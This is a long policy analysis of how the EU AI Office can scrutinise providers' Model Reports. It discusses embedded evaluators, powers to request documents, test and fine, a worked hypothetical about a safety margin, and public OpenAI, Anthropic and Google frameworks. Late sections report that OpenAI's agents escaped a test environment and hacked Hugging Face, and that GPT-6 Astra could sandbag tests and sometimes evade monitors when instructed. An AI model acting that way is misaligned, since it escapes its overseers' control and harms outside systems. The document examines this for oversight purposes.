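In September 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to host outside evaluators and give them much closer access than the Code requires. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

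Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models, question staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. This role is closer to a safety assessor's than anything in Appendix 3.5.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release. It also argues that much of the risk depends on the controls around the model, which a test of the model does not examine. Apollo cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it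 has a stake in the conclusion. Its point about timing still applies to the Code, which requires checks during development but does not require outsiders to take part in them.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has gone furthest. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

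Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Independence from the laboratories

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so it should easily pass the Code's financial test. It is less clear whether people who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers would pass the test of operational dependence, because closer access makes an evaluator's work depend more on the company's continued permission.

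Accenture is a harder case. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms are also commercial partners. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture could presumably survive losing its evaluation fees, but a critical report might put a much larger relationship at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

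Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The biggest difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, while Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them.

OpenAI said in early October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had already dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Either way, embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to.

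### Whether embedded evaluators see the Model Report

METR, an outside evaluator, has already done something close to a safety assessor's work on another document, Anthropic's pilot risk report, which is the company's own account of the dangers of its models. METR used unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has since worked on several more such reviews and will publish the results of its risk assessments. In these reviews, METR questions the company's reasoning as well as its test scores.

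It is not publicly known whether METR or any other embedded evaluator sees the Model Report that Anthropic sends to the AI Office. METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so they may be able to read it, and Anthropic may well use much of the same reasoning in the Model Report and its own risk reports. But the public descriptions of METR's role concern those risk reports, and the Code does not require anyone to show the Model Report to an evaluator.

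METR's criticism also might not reach the AI Office with the report. Measure 7.4 covers reports from evaluators who took part in the tests under Appendix 3.5, so Anthropic would not have to attach a review by an organisation that had examined only Anthropic's reasoning. The Office could read the review if METR published it, though the published version might be redacted and might appear some time after the release.

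## What the AI Office can do with a report

An outside evaluator may never see Larkfield's Model Report, but the AI Office always receives it, by the day of release or a few weeks later. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the Office to do anything next, such as approve the model, reply to the company or read the report by a particular date. Larkfield could go on selling the model for a year without hearing from the Office.

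The Office's silence is not acceptance, so Larkfield could not rely on it if an objection came later. But once the Office has received a report, even if nobody has read it, the report meets one of the conditions for using the model as a safe reference for later models.

The Office can ask questions, test models and demand changes, and the Commission can impose fines, but the Office has no power to accept or refuse reports. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, only the Commission may enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the Office. A national authority with doubts about Larkfield's model can ask the Commission to act if it needs that help for its own tasks, but the authority cannot reject the report.

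### Monitoring, alerts and complaints

The Office may take any necessary action to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow codes of practice, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. It can do this without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Monitoring alone does not require the provider to do anything, so the provider has nothing to contest.

The same article lets companies that build products on a model complain that its provider has broken the Act, if they give their reasons. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. These companies do not see the Model Report, so they are more likely to complain about a failure they have noticed than about the provider's reasoning. The provider's own staff have seen that reasoning, and the Commission has given them a confidential whistleblower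 tool, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Larkfield tester who thought the hacking tasks were too easy could use it to tell the Office what the report left out.

The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office. The Commission had appointed the experts for two-year terms by early June, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

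The Office may then use any of its other powers, after informing the AI Board. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the article uses only the word "may", so the Office can decide to do nothing. The provider has no right to answer the alert itself and can respond only once the Office acts on it.

The panel has no right under these articles to see every Model Report. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but only if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. An expert who has read only Larkfield's public summary, if there is one, may not know enough about its safety margins to suspect a problem.

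### Requests for documents

Under Article 91, as amended to 27 July 2026 and published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

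The provider has to reply, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. It could argue that the Commission doesn't need the information, but Article 91 has no procedure for that objection, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep documentation that the AI Office can request, including technical descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. The Office can also request records of key decisions and choices of method, which a signatory may have kept in different places across the company.

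Records of decisions are more useful for testing a safety argument, but less likely to exist in a usable form. Larkfield might have recorded that it chose a margin of seven points without recording why, or whether anyone proposed ten. The Office can still ask for an explanation, but it would get reasons written for a regulator months after the decision and would have to judge whether they were the real ones.

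### The Office's own evaluations

The Office can test a model as well as request documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows testing on two grounds, in each case after the Office has consulted the AI Board. The Office can assess a provider's compliance when the answers to requests under Article 91 were insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground does not depend on an earlier request, so an Office worried about systemic risks could go straight to testing.

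The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs these evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand as much access as the provider's own employees have to the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure that runs the model. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation depends on it. A company that could see the Office's questions could prepare its next model for them.

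These terms are much stronger than those for the evaluators a provider hires, but the Commission must stay within the purpose of the evaluation. Its decision must specify the means of access, the conditions and the time limit. The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, as with other binding Commission decisions.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts. In judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts are not an automatic bar, but considering them could rule out some of the best-qualified testers, because few organisations know how to test the most advanced models and many of those work for the companies that make them. A provider may object to an expert in writing. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection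 "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, which a provider would rarely be able to show.

An evaluation tests the model, not the argument in the report. The Office's testers would refute the argument if they found that Larkfield's model could do far more than the report claimed. But if they got the same score as Larkfield, they still would not know how much better the model might do in six months.

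### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and providers' representatives in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
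- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, the basis for the Model Report. The Commission therefore has no express power to make Larkfield repeat its risk assessment or write a better justification. It might be able to require some of this under Article 53, since the Code's second draft based the report partly on that article's duty to keep technical documentation. That duty would support a request for fuller test records better than a request for better reasoning.

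The third item sets no condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could have a model withdrawn without the evaluation that is required before it can request a better filter. A court would probably not accept this reading in an ordinary case, because a withdrawal is hardly "necessary and appropriate" if nobody has tried anything milder.

Before any of these steps, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Otherwise, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, as explained in a recital reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, and the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before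 it takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Fines and interim measures

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to properly answer a request for documents or information, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation.

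Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in up to 50 pages plus evidence, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's file. If fined, the provider can go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

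If Larkfield had a turnover of two billion euros, the largest possible fine would be 60 million euros, the same as the yearly cost of the specialist reviewers it decided not to hire. A company that thought only about fines could reasonably take the risk. Losing access to the European market would cost it much more, so the Office's influence depends largely on whether providers believe the Office would restrict a model.

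The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the Commission has to a power to stop a release. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that there appears at first sight to be an infringement. But the Model Report may not arrive until the day of release, in which case the Commission would have to base any earlier order on something else, such as the Framework or information from staff.

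A provider could also challenge the legal basis for the power. The Act authorises the Commission to lay down arrangements and safeguards for its proceedings, and a ban on selling a model is arguably neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

### A margin the Office does not accept

Larkfield's biology test shows how the powers would fit together. Suppose the company's June 2027 report uses the narrower pair of margins, adding seven points for abilities its testers may have missed and four for better tools. This raises the model's score from 38 to 49, just below the tier that starts at 50, so Larkfield releases the model without special safeguards.

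| Date | Step | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | An official notices that the margin leaves the model one point short of the tier | How soon anyone must read the report, and what makes a margin "appropriate" |
| August | In an informal discussion, Larkfield says that seven points reflects its testers' experience | What happens if the two sides still disagree |
| September | The Commission requests the records behind the margin. They show that Larkfield's last three models gained 7, 11 and 12 points after release | Whether a margin should cover the average past error or the largest |
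| November | After consulting the AI Board, the Office tests the model with employee-level access | How long the Office may take, and whether it must share its results |
| January 2028 | The Office's testers have reached 46. With Larkfield's own four points for better tools, the total is 50 | Whether reaching a provider's own tier is a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| February | Larkfield offers to add the safeguards, and the Commission makes the offer binding | Whether the original margin broke the law |

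In September, Larkfield's best answer would have been that its earlier models were smaller and its testers had since improved. The Office could not have refuted that from documents. By January it could, because Larkfield had allowed a margin of seven points for abilities its testers missed, and the Office's testers found a gap of eight.

Even then, the Office has shown only that Larkfield's model reaches a threshold Larkfield chose. To demand safeguards under Article 93, it has to show a serious concern about the risk itself. If Larkfield had started the tier at 60, a score of 46 would have been within the company's own rules, and the Office would have needed its own view of how dangerous that score is.

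The Code could resolve the dispute earlier. Once Larkfield learned of the Office's result, it would have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer held. As a signatory, it would then have to update the report and bring the risk back within its criteria without waiting for an order. If it refused, the Commission could request the safeguards and fine Larkfield if it ignored the request. That would be simpler than proving that the original margin was negligent.

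The public could use the model without the safeguards for about eight months. Interim measures would have been hard to justify, because the dispute was over a single point and the Office had no evidence of urgent danger before it ran its own tests.

### A bad justification and the law

Suppose instead that the Office's testers had also scored 38, and the only fault was in Larkfield's reasoning. Larkfield would have broken its promise in the Code to give a detailed justification, but the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, and Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not mention a justification. A bad justification is therefore evidence of an infringement rather than an infringement in itself.

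The strength of that evidence depends on what went wrong. If Larkfield's files contained a careful analysis that somebody summarised badly in the report, the company would have assessed the risk but failed to explain it. If the files contained nothing better than the report, the Office could conclude that Larkfield had never properly assessed the risk, which would infringe Article 55 even if the model turned out to be harmless. The records under Measure 10.1 matter most here because they can help the Office tell which of these happened.

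Before it could fine a signatory, the Commission would have to establish an infringement, along with intent or negligence. Filing a worthless justification does not establish an infringement by itself, although one can argue for a stricter reading, because the signatory has lost its main evidence of compliance with the Act and may have no other.

A provider that has not signed the Code owes the Office no Model Report, but it still has to show that it complies by other means. If it chose to send a written safety argument, a weak one would do it more damage than Larkfield's, because it could not also point to its adherence to the Code's other nine commitments on safety and security. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) expected providers who took this route to face closer scrutiny. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Article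 101 does not specify that they lower the fine, and a judge might think that a broken commitment should not.

False statements are easier to punish. Article 101 allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but it lists this in the same point as failing to answer a request under Article 91. A provider could therefore argue that the rule applies only to replies to requests, and that it sent its Model Report under the Code without one. The Office can avoid this argument by formally requesting the report it already has. If Larkfield then sent the same misleading text again, it would clearly be liable.

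### Review after release or acceptance before it

An offshore operator may not run its platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas a model stays on sale while the Office reviews its report. When acceptance must come first, delay hurts the company, which then has every reason to write a clear argument and answer questions quickly. Prior acceptance can also prevent harm that no later order could undo. If Larkfield had published its model's weights, for example, a recall would not retrieve the downloaded copies. Later review lets the Office use evidence of how people really use a model and spend its time on the few reports that worry it. A small office that had to review every report before release would either delay harmless models or approve arguments it had barely read, and companies could cite the approval when something went wrong. It would also have to decide which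 reports to refuse without an agreed standard for how much risk is too much. The case for prior acceptance is therefore strongest for powerful models with downloadable weights, because the Office's later powers are least effective for these.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August, European officials could examine the most advanced models only if companies let them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Among public authorities, only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

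The Commission gained its formal powers on 2 August. Its question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases in which they are not sufficient. These dialogues are private, so the Office may have objected to a Model Report, and a provider may have changed it, without anyone outside knowing.

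The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under the Act's rules for some AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but providers of general-purpose models do not have that choice under Article 91.

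Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that leading developers had received questions, but did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55. Separate requests, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. By October, the Commission was studying replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 describes all of these replies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most were about copyright and training data.

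The published descriptions of the safety questions do not mention safety margins, acceptance criteria or the reasons for releasing a model. The full questions are not public, so the Office may have asked about these too.

The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about recent safety incidents at both companies, came closer to the argument in a Model Report. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has warned that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a provider's justification relied on monitoring, its answer to that question could be grounds for updating its report.

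By early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine had become public. That is not surprising after four months, since even Larkfield's fairly smooth case took longer. But a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with every further step, up to fining providers and removing models from the market.

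### Staff and expertise

The same open letter called on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their test results and use of computing power. Soder and Prović had named capacity and technical expertise as the Office's first challenge when the Code appeared.

The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Financial Express, relaying the Associated Press, reported that the Office had gained 38 staff by the end of July, but it is unclear whether the 140 includes them. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

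If between 5 and 15 companies have models in the systemic-risk category, a unit of 40 has roughly three to eight people per company, who also handle incidents, Frameworks and guidance. Their backgrounds suit them to repeating a hacking test, but judging whether a seven-point margin was reasonable takes experience closer to a safety assessor's, and the published figures do not show how many of them have it.

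Martino Lena mentions Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. The Commission can already demand the same access that a company's employees have, but only for a particular evaluation and for a limited time, so a permanent team would need either the company's consent or, probably, a change in the law. Unlike the evaluators whom Anthropic invites, such a team would not depend on the company for its place. It could also compare the justification in a Model Report with what staff had said before the release. Staffing is the obstacle, because two officials at each of 15 companies would take 30 people, most of the present safety unit.

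## What providers have published and filed so far

The AI Office must keep Model Reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the real ones contain a better argument than Larkfield's. Outsiders can read companies' public risk policies, the system cards released with new models, and any summaries a company chooses to publish, but the filed reports may contain much more reasoning than these documents.

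It is unclear how many Model Reports exist. The duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, but Christoph, writing in February 2026, expected a company to start preparing the first report only that spring. By early December, no provider was known to have published a document labelled as the summary of a Model Report. This is not necessarily a breach, because the Code requires a summary only when one is necessary, and a company could argue that its system card makes one unnecessary. OpenAI lets customers request documentation under the AI Act through an online form, but this is presumably the technical information that the Act requires for companies building on a model, not the Model Report.

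### Company policies before the duties applied

Many large developers already had written policies on dangerous capabilities when the duties began. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, with the Code's third draft. For most measures in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies. It came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, so it records what companies had promised before any of them signed.

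The paper notes that this finding does not show that the companies would have complied. Suppose Larkfield's old policy promised to consider whether a model was safe before releasing it. That promise would be relevant to a measure on acceptance criteria and safety margins, but it would provide neither. Five companies may also be less than half of the sample. Companies had often promised the kind of work the Code requires without promising to meet its standard, so the finding is compatible with CSET's judgement that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

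In November 2025, some companies' policies were still older than the Code. A Future of Life Institute (2025) table comparing companies' risk governance with the Code's measures used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 14 May and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April. Google DeepMind's policy dated from 22 September and xAI's from 20 August, three weeks after xAI announced it would sign the safety chapter. The table also included a policy from Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

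### Frameworks published since

OpenAI has been the most explicit about the Code. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The same document serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). In its announcement, OpenAI said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. The new document omits the Preparedness Framework's marginal-risk clause.

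The Framework was public by 31 July 2026, when OpenAI referred to it in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI said that it had contributed to the Code and endorsed it, that the Framework explained how the company's practices aligned with the Code, and that it would keep strengthening its approach to compliance. It listed "model reporting" among the areas its frameworks guide, but did not say whether it had filed a Model Report or for which models. It also did not mention that its agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month.

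When the Code appeared, Anthropic said that its Frameworks under the Code would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 19 December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53. On its commitments page, Anthropic now describes this as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which may well include the Code. It also says there that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may differ from what the law requires. Someone who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the better known of the two, therefore can't be sure which acceptance criteria Anthropic has given the AI Office.

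Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is dated 17 April. Google presents it as a set of protocols for severe risks that complements its other safety practices. Any of these companies may have sent the Office a different or longer document, because providers must submit their Frameworks unredacted.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's public Framework is one example of a company's acceptance criteria. It has three capability tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

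OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better defence than testing beforehand. It has not yet settled on a way to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The preference for monitoring is sensible, because a campaign to influence an election depends more on how people use a model than on its score in a test. But the Code makes no exception for this risk, so OpenAI would need either to include tiers in the full Framework or to give the AI Office a good explanation for their absence.

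The published tiers are also defined by descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but it doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the next tier. The full Framework must match safeguards to tiers, but the public version only promises to tailor safeguards to the model's capability.

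OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, reports that the model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That is close to the description of the third and highest cyber tier in the published Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

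### Two OpenAI documents against Measure 7.2

In the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, a co-author of the mapping study, described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office. If that were right, public documents would be a good guide to the filed ones. Measure 7.2 is the best place to check, because it covers more than companies traditionally put in a system card.

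The table compares those items with OpenAI's public Framework, which sets its general rules, and with its overview of Astra, which applies those rules to one model. Neither document is a filed report, and the overview is a short introduction to a much longer system card.

| Item in Measure 7.2 | OpenAI's Framework | OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the risks are acceptable | OpenAI promises to document a justification for each model | None. OpenAI mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
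| The safety margin | OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins, and has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out | None |
| Conditions that would defeat the claim | OpenAI promises to document them | None |
| How the company decided | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may contribute | OpenAI describes its tests and safeguards but not who decided or how they weighed the results |

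OpenAI's promise closely follows the wording of Measure 7.2, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification may fail. OpenAI therefore treats a Model Report as more than a list of results, at least on paper. Elsewhere in the document, it describes the report more simply as a record of its risk assessment and mitigation results, and equates it with the "Transparency Reports" of the California law.

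In the public overview, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview does not give the number of flags, and a drop from 20 to 10 would mean something very different from a drop from 2,000 to 1,000. Even with the number, a reader would need to know how many flags OpenAI considers too many, because a comparison with an older model can show improvement without showing that either model is safe enough.

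OpenAI comes close to a complete argument on one point, the loss of monitoring that Martino Lena discusses. When testers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI responds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

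OpenAI uses tests to show that Astra is well aligned, but this evidence is weakened by its own finding that Astra can underperform in tests without detection when instructed to. The model might also do so without instruction. OpenAI may have a good reply, for example that its training makes such behaviour unlikely or that other methods confirm the result. An assessor would want to see that reply written down under Measure 7.2.

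The finding is also relevant to which of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers Astra belongs in. A model in the second tier matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably" evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra evaded some monitors "sometimes", so a lenient reading would put it in the first tier. But OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, which suggests the second. The overview does not mention the tier.

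If OpenAI released Astra in the EU on 3 September as a new model, the AI Office should have had the full Model Report by 24 September, even with the 15-day extension. OpenAI was also correcting the public card during this period. Its change log records corrected results for a health benchmark on 22 September, and a rewritten section on how the model reasons about its own monitoring. Keeping the Model Report as up to date as the card would serve the Office well, although a corrected health score would matter much less to the justification than a new tier.

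### Risk ratings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic states levels of risk more directly. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Code requires much the same kind of revision and explanation when a provider's justification loses its support.

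A rating of "low" does not establish that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic must have thought it was, since it released the models, but a reader needs to know what level of risk it would consider unacceptable and whether a "medium" rating would have stopped the release. Some of that reasoning may be in Anthropic's risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months and which go beyond the analysis in its system cards. A system card alone is therefore a poor basis for judging whether Anthropic's reasoning would satisfy Measure 7.2.

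Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, contains an argument much like the Code's rule on similarly safe or safer models. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. A comparison of overall capability would not be enough under the Code, which requires providers to compare the models separately for each risk.

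The argument also depended on a rating that Anthropic revised within weeks. If the new, higher rating also applies to Fable 5, the July card compares Opus 5 with a model no longer rated "very low" risk. The change may be too small to matter. But if the Model Report for Opus 5 contained the same argument, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the revision materially undermined it, and only Anthropic and the Office would know what it decided.

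### Comparing providers on biological risk

The AI Office has the reports that the public lacks, but it may not be able to compare them. GovAI's report on biological risks, published on 19 October 2026, was the work of experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Besides the limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new findings, they identify two other obstacles to oversight:

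- Providers use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats, so it is hard to set their results side by side.
- Providers have mostly tested for ordinary public release and have given less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, in which vetted users may get abilities that the public version refuses to provide.

A model's risk rating can depend on the baseline used. OpenAI's Framework defines its second tier for biological and chemical threats by how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Another company might compare its model with today's search engines, many of which include AI. The same model would look more dangerous against the 2021 tools, because those tools are less helpful. Both companies could then write "moderate" in their reports and mean different things.

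Trusted access has become a common way to release models with dangerous abilities. Mondaq describes Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as the kind of staged access that guidance on systemic risk suggests. Restricting access is a safeguard, but vetted users may be able to do far more damage with the model than the public could. A justification based only on the public version would leave out these users, although the provider has to list every version it offers and how their risks differ.

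GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. It says providers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, and set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. They should report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and match each capability threshold to a named response. They should also use a standard format to report uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

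Specifying in advance how a provider will respond to a given score would do the most to strengthen the argument for safety. A provider that had written "at this score, we add customer identity checks" could not later decide that a promise to tailor its safeguards was enough. The other four proposals would mainly improve the evidence. GovAI does not propose a test for whether a given amount of uplift is acceptable, so two providers could report identical figures in the same format and still draw opposite conclusions.

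Some of the recommendations depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. In February, Christoph had made a related proposal that the Office publish a common template for evaluation results before enforcement began in August. The template would cover the version tested, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, and the statistics. He warned that free-form reports would leave regulators in each country to devise their own templates. Two months into enforcement, GovAI still listed differing formats among the main problems.

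### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident is a better test than any published policy of whether a provider fulfils its duty to revise its reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had five days from that discovery, until 25 July, to file a first report.

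OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to one likely gap. The duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released.

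The two accounts are consistent if something other than that model brought the incident under the Act. The word "chiefly" suggests that other models took part, and some of them may have been on sale in the EU. An attack by unreleased models alone could fall outside the reporting duty, even if it did the same damage. The company would still risk little by reporting it, since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

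| Duty under the Code | Did the attack trigger it? | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident to the AI Office | Probably, unless only unreleased models count | OpenAI notified the Office, but the contents are not public |
| Write a Model Report for the research model | No, because OpenAI never placed it on the EU market | Nothing suggests that one exists |
| Update the Model Reports of similar models on sale | Plausibly, because an incident with a similar model can be grounds for an update | Nothing |
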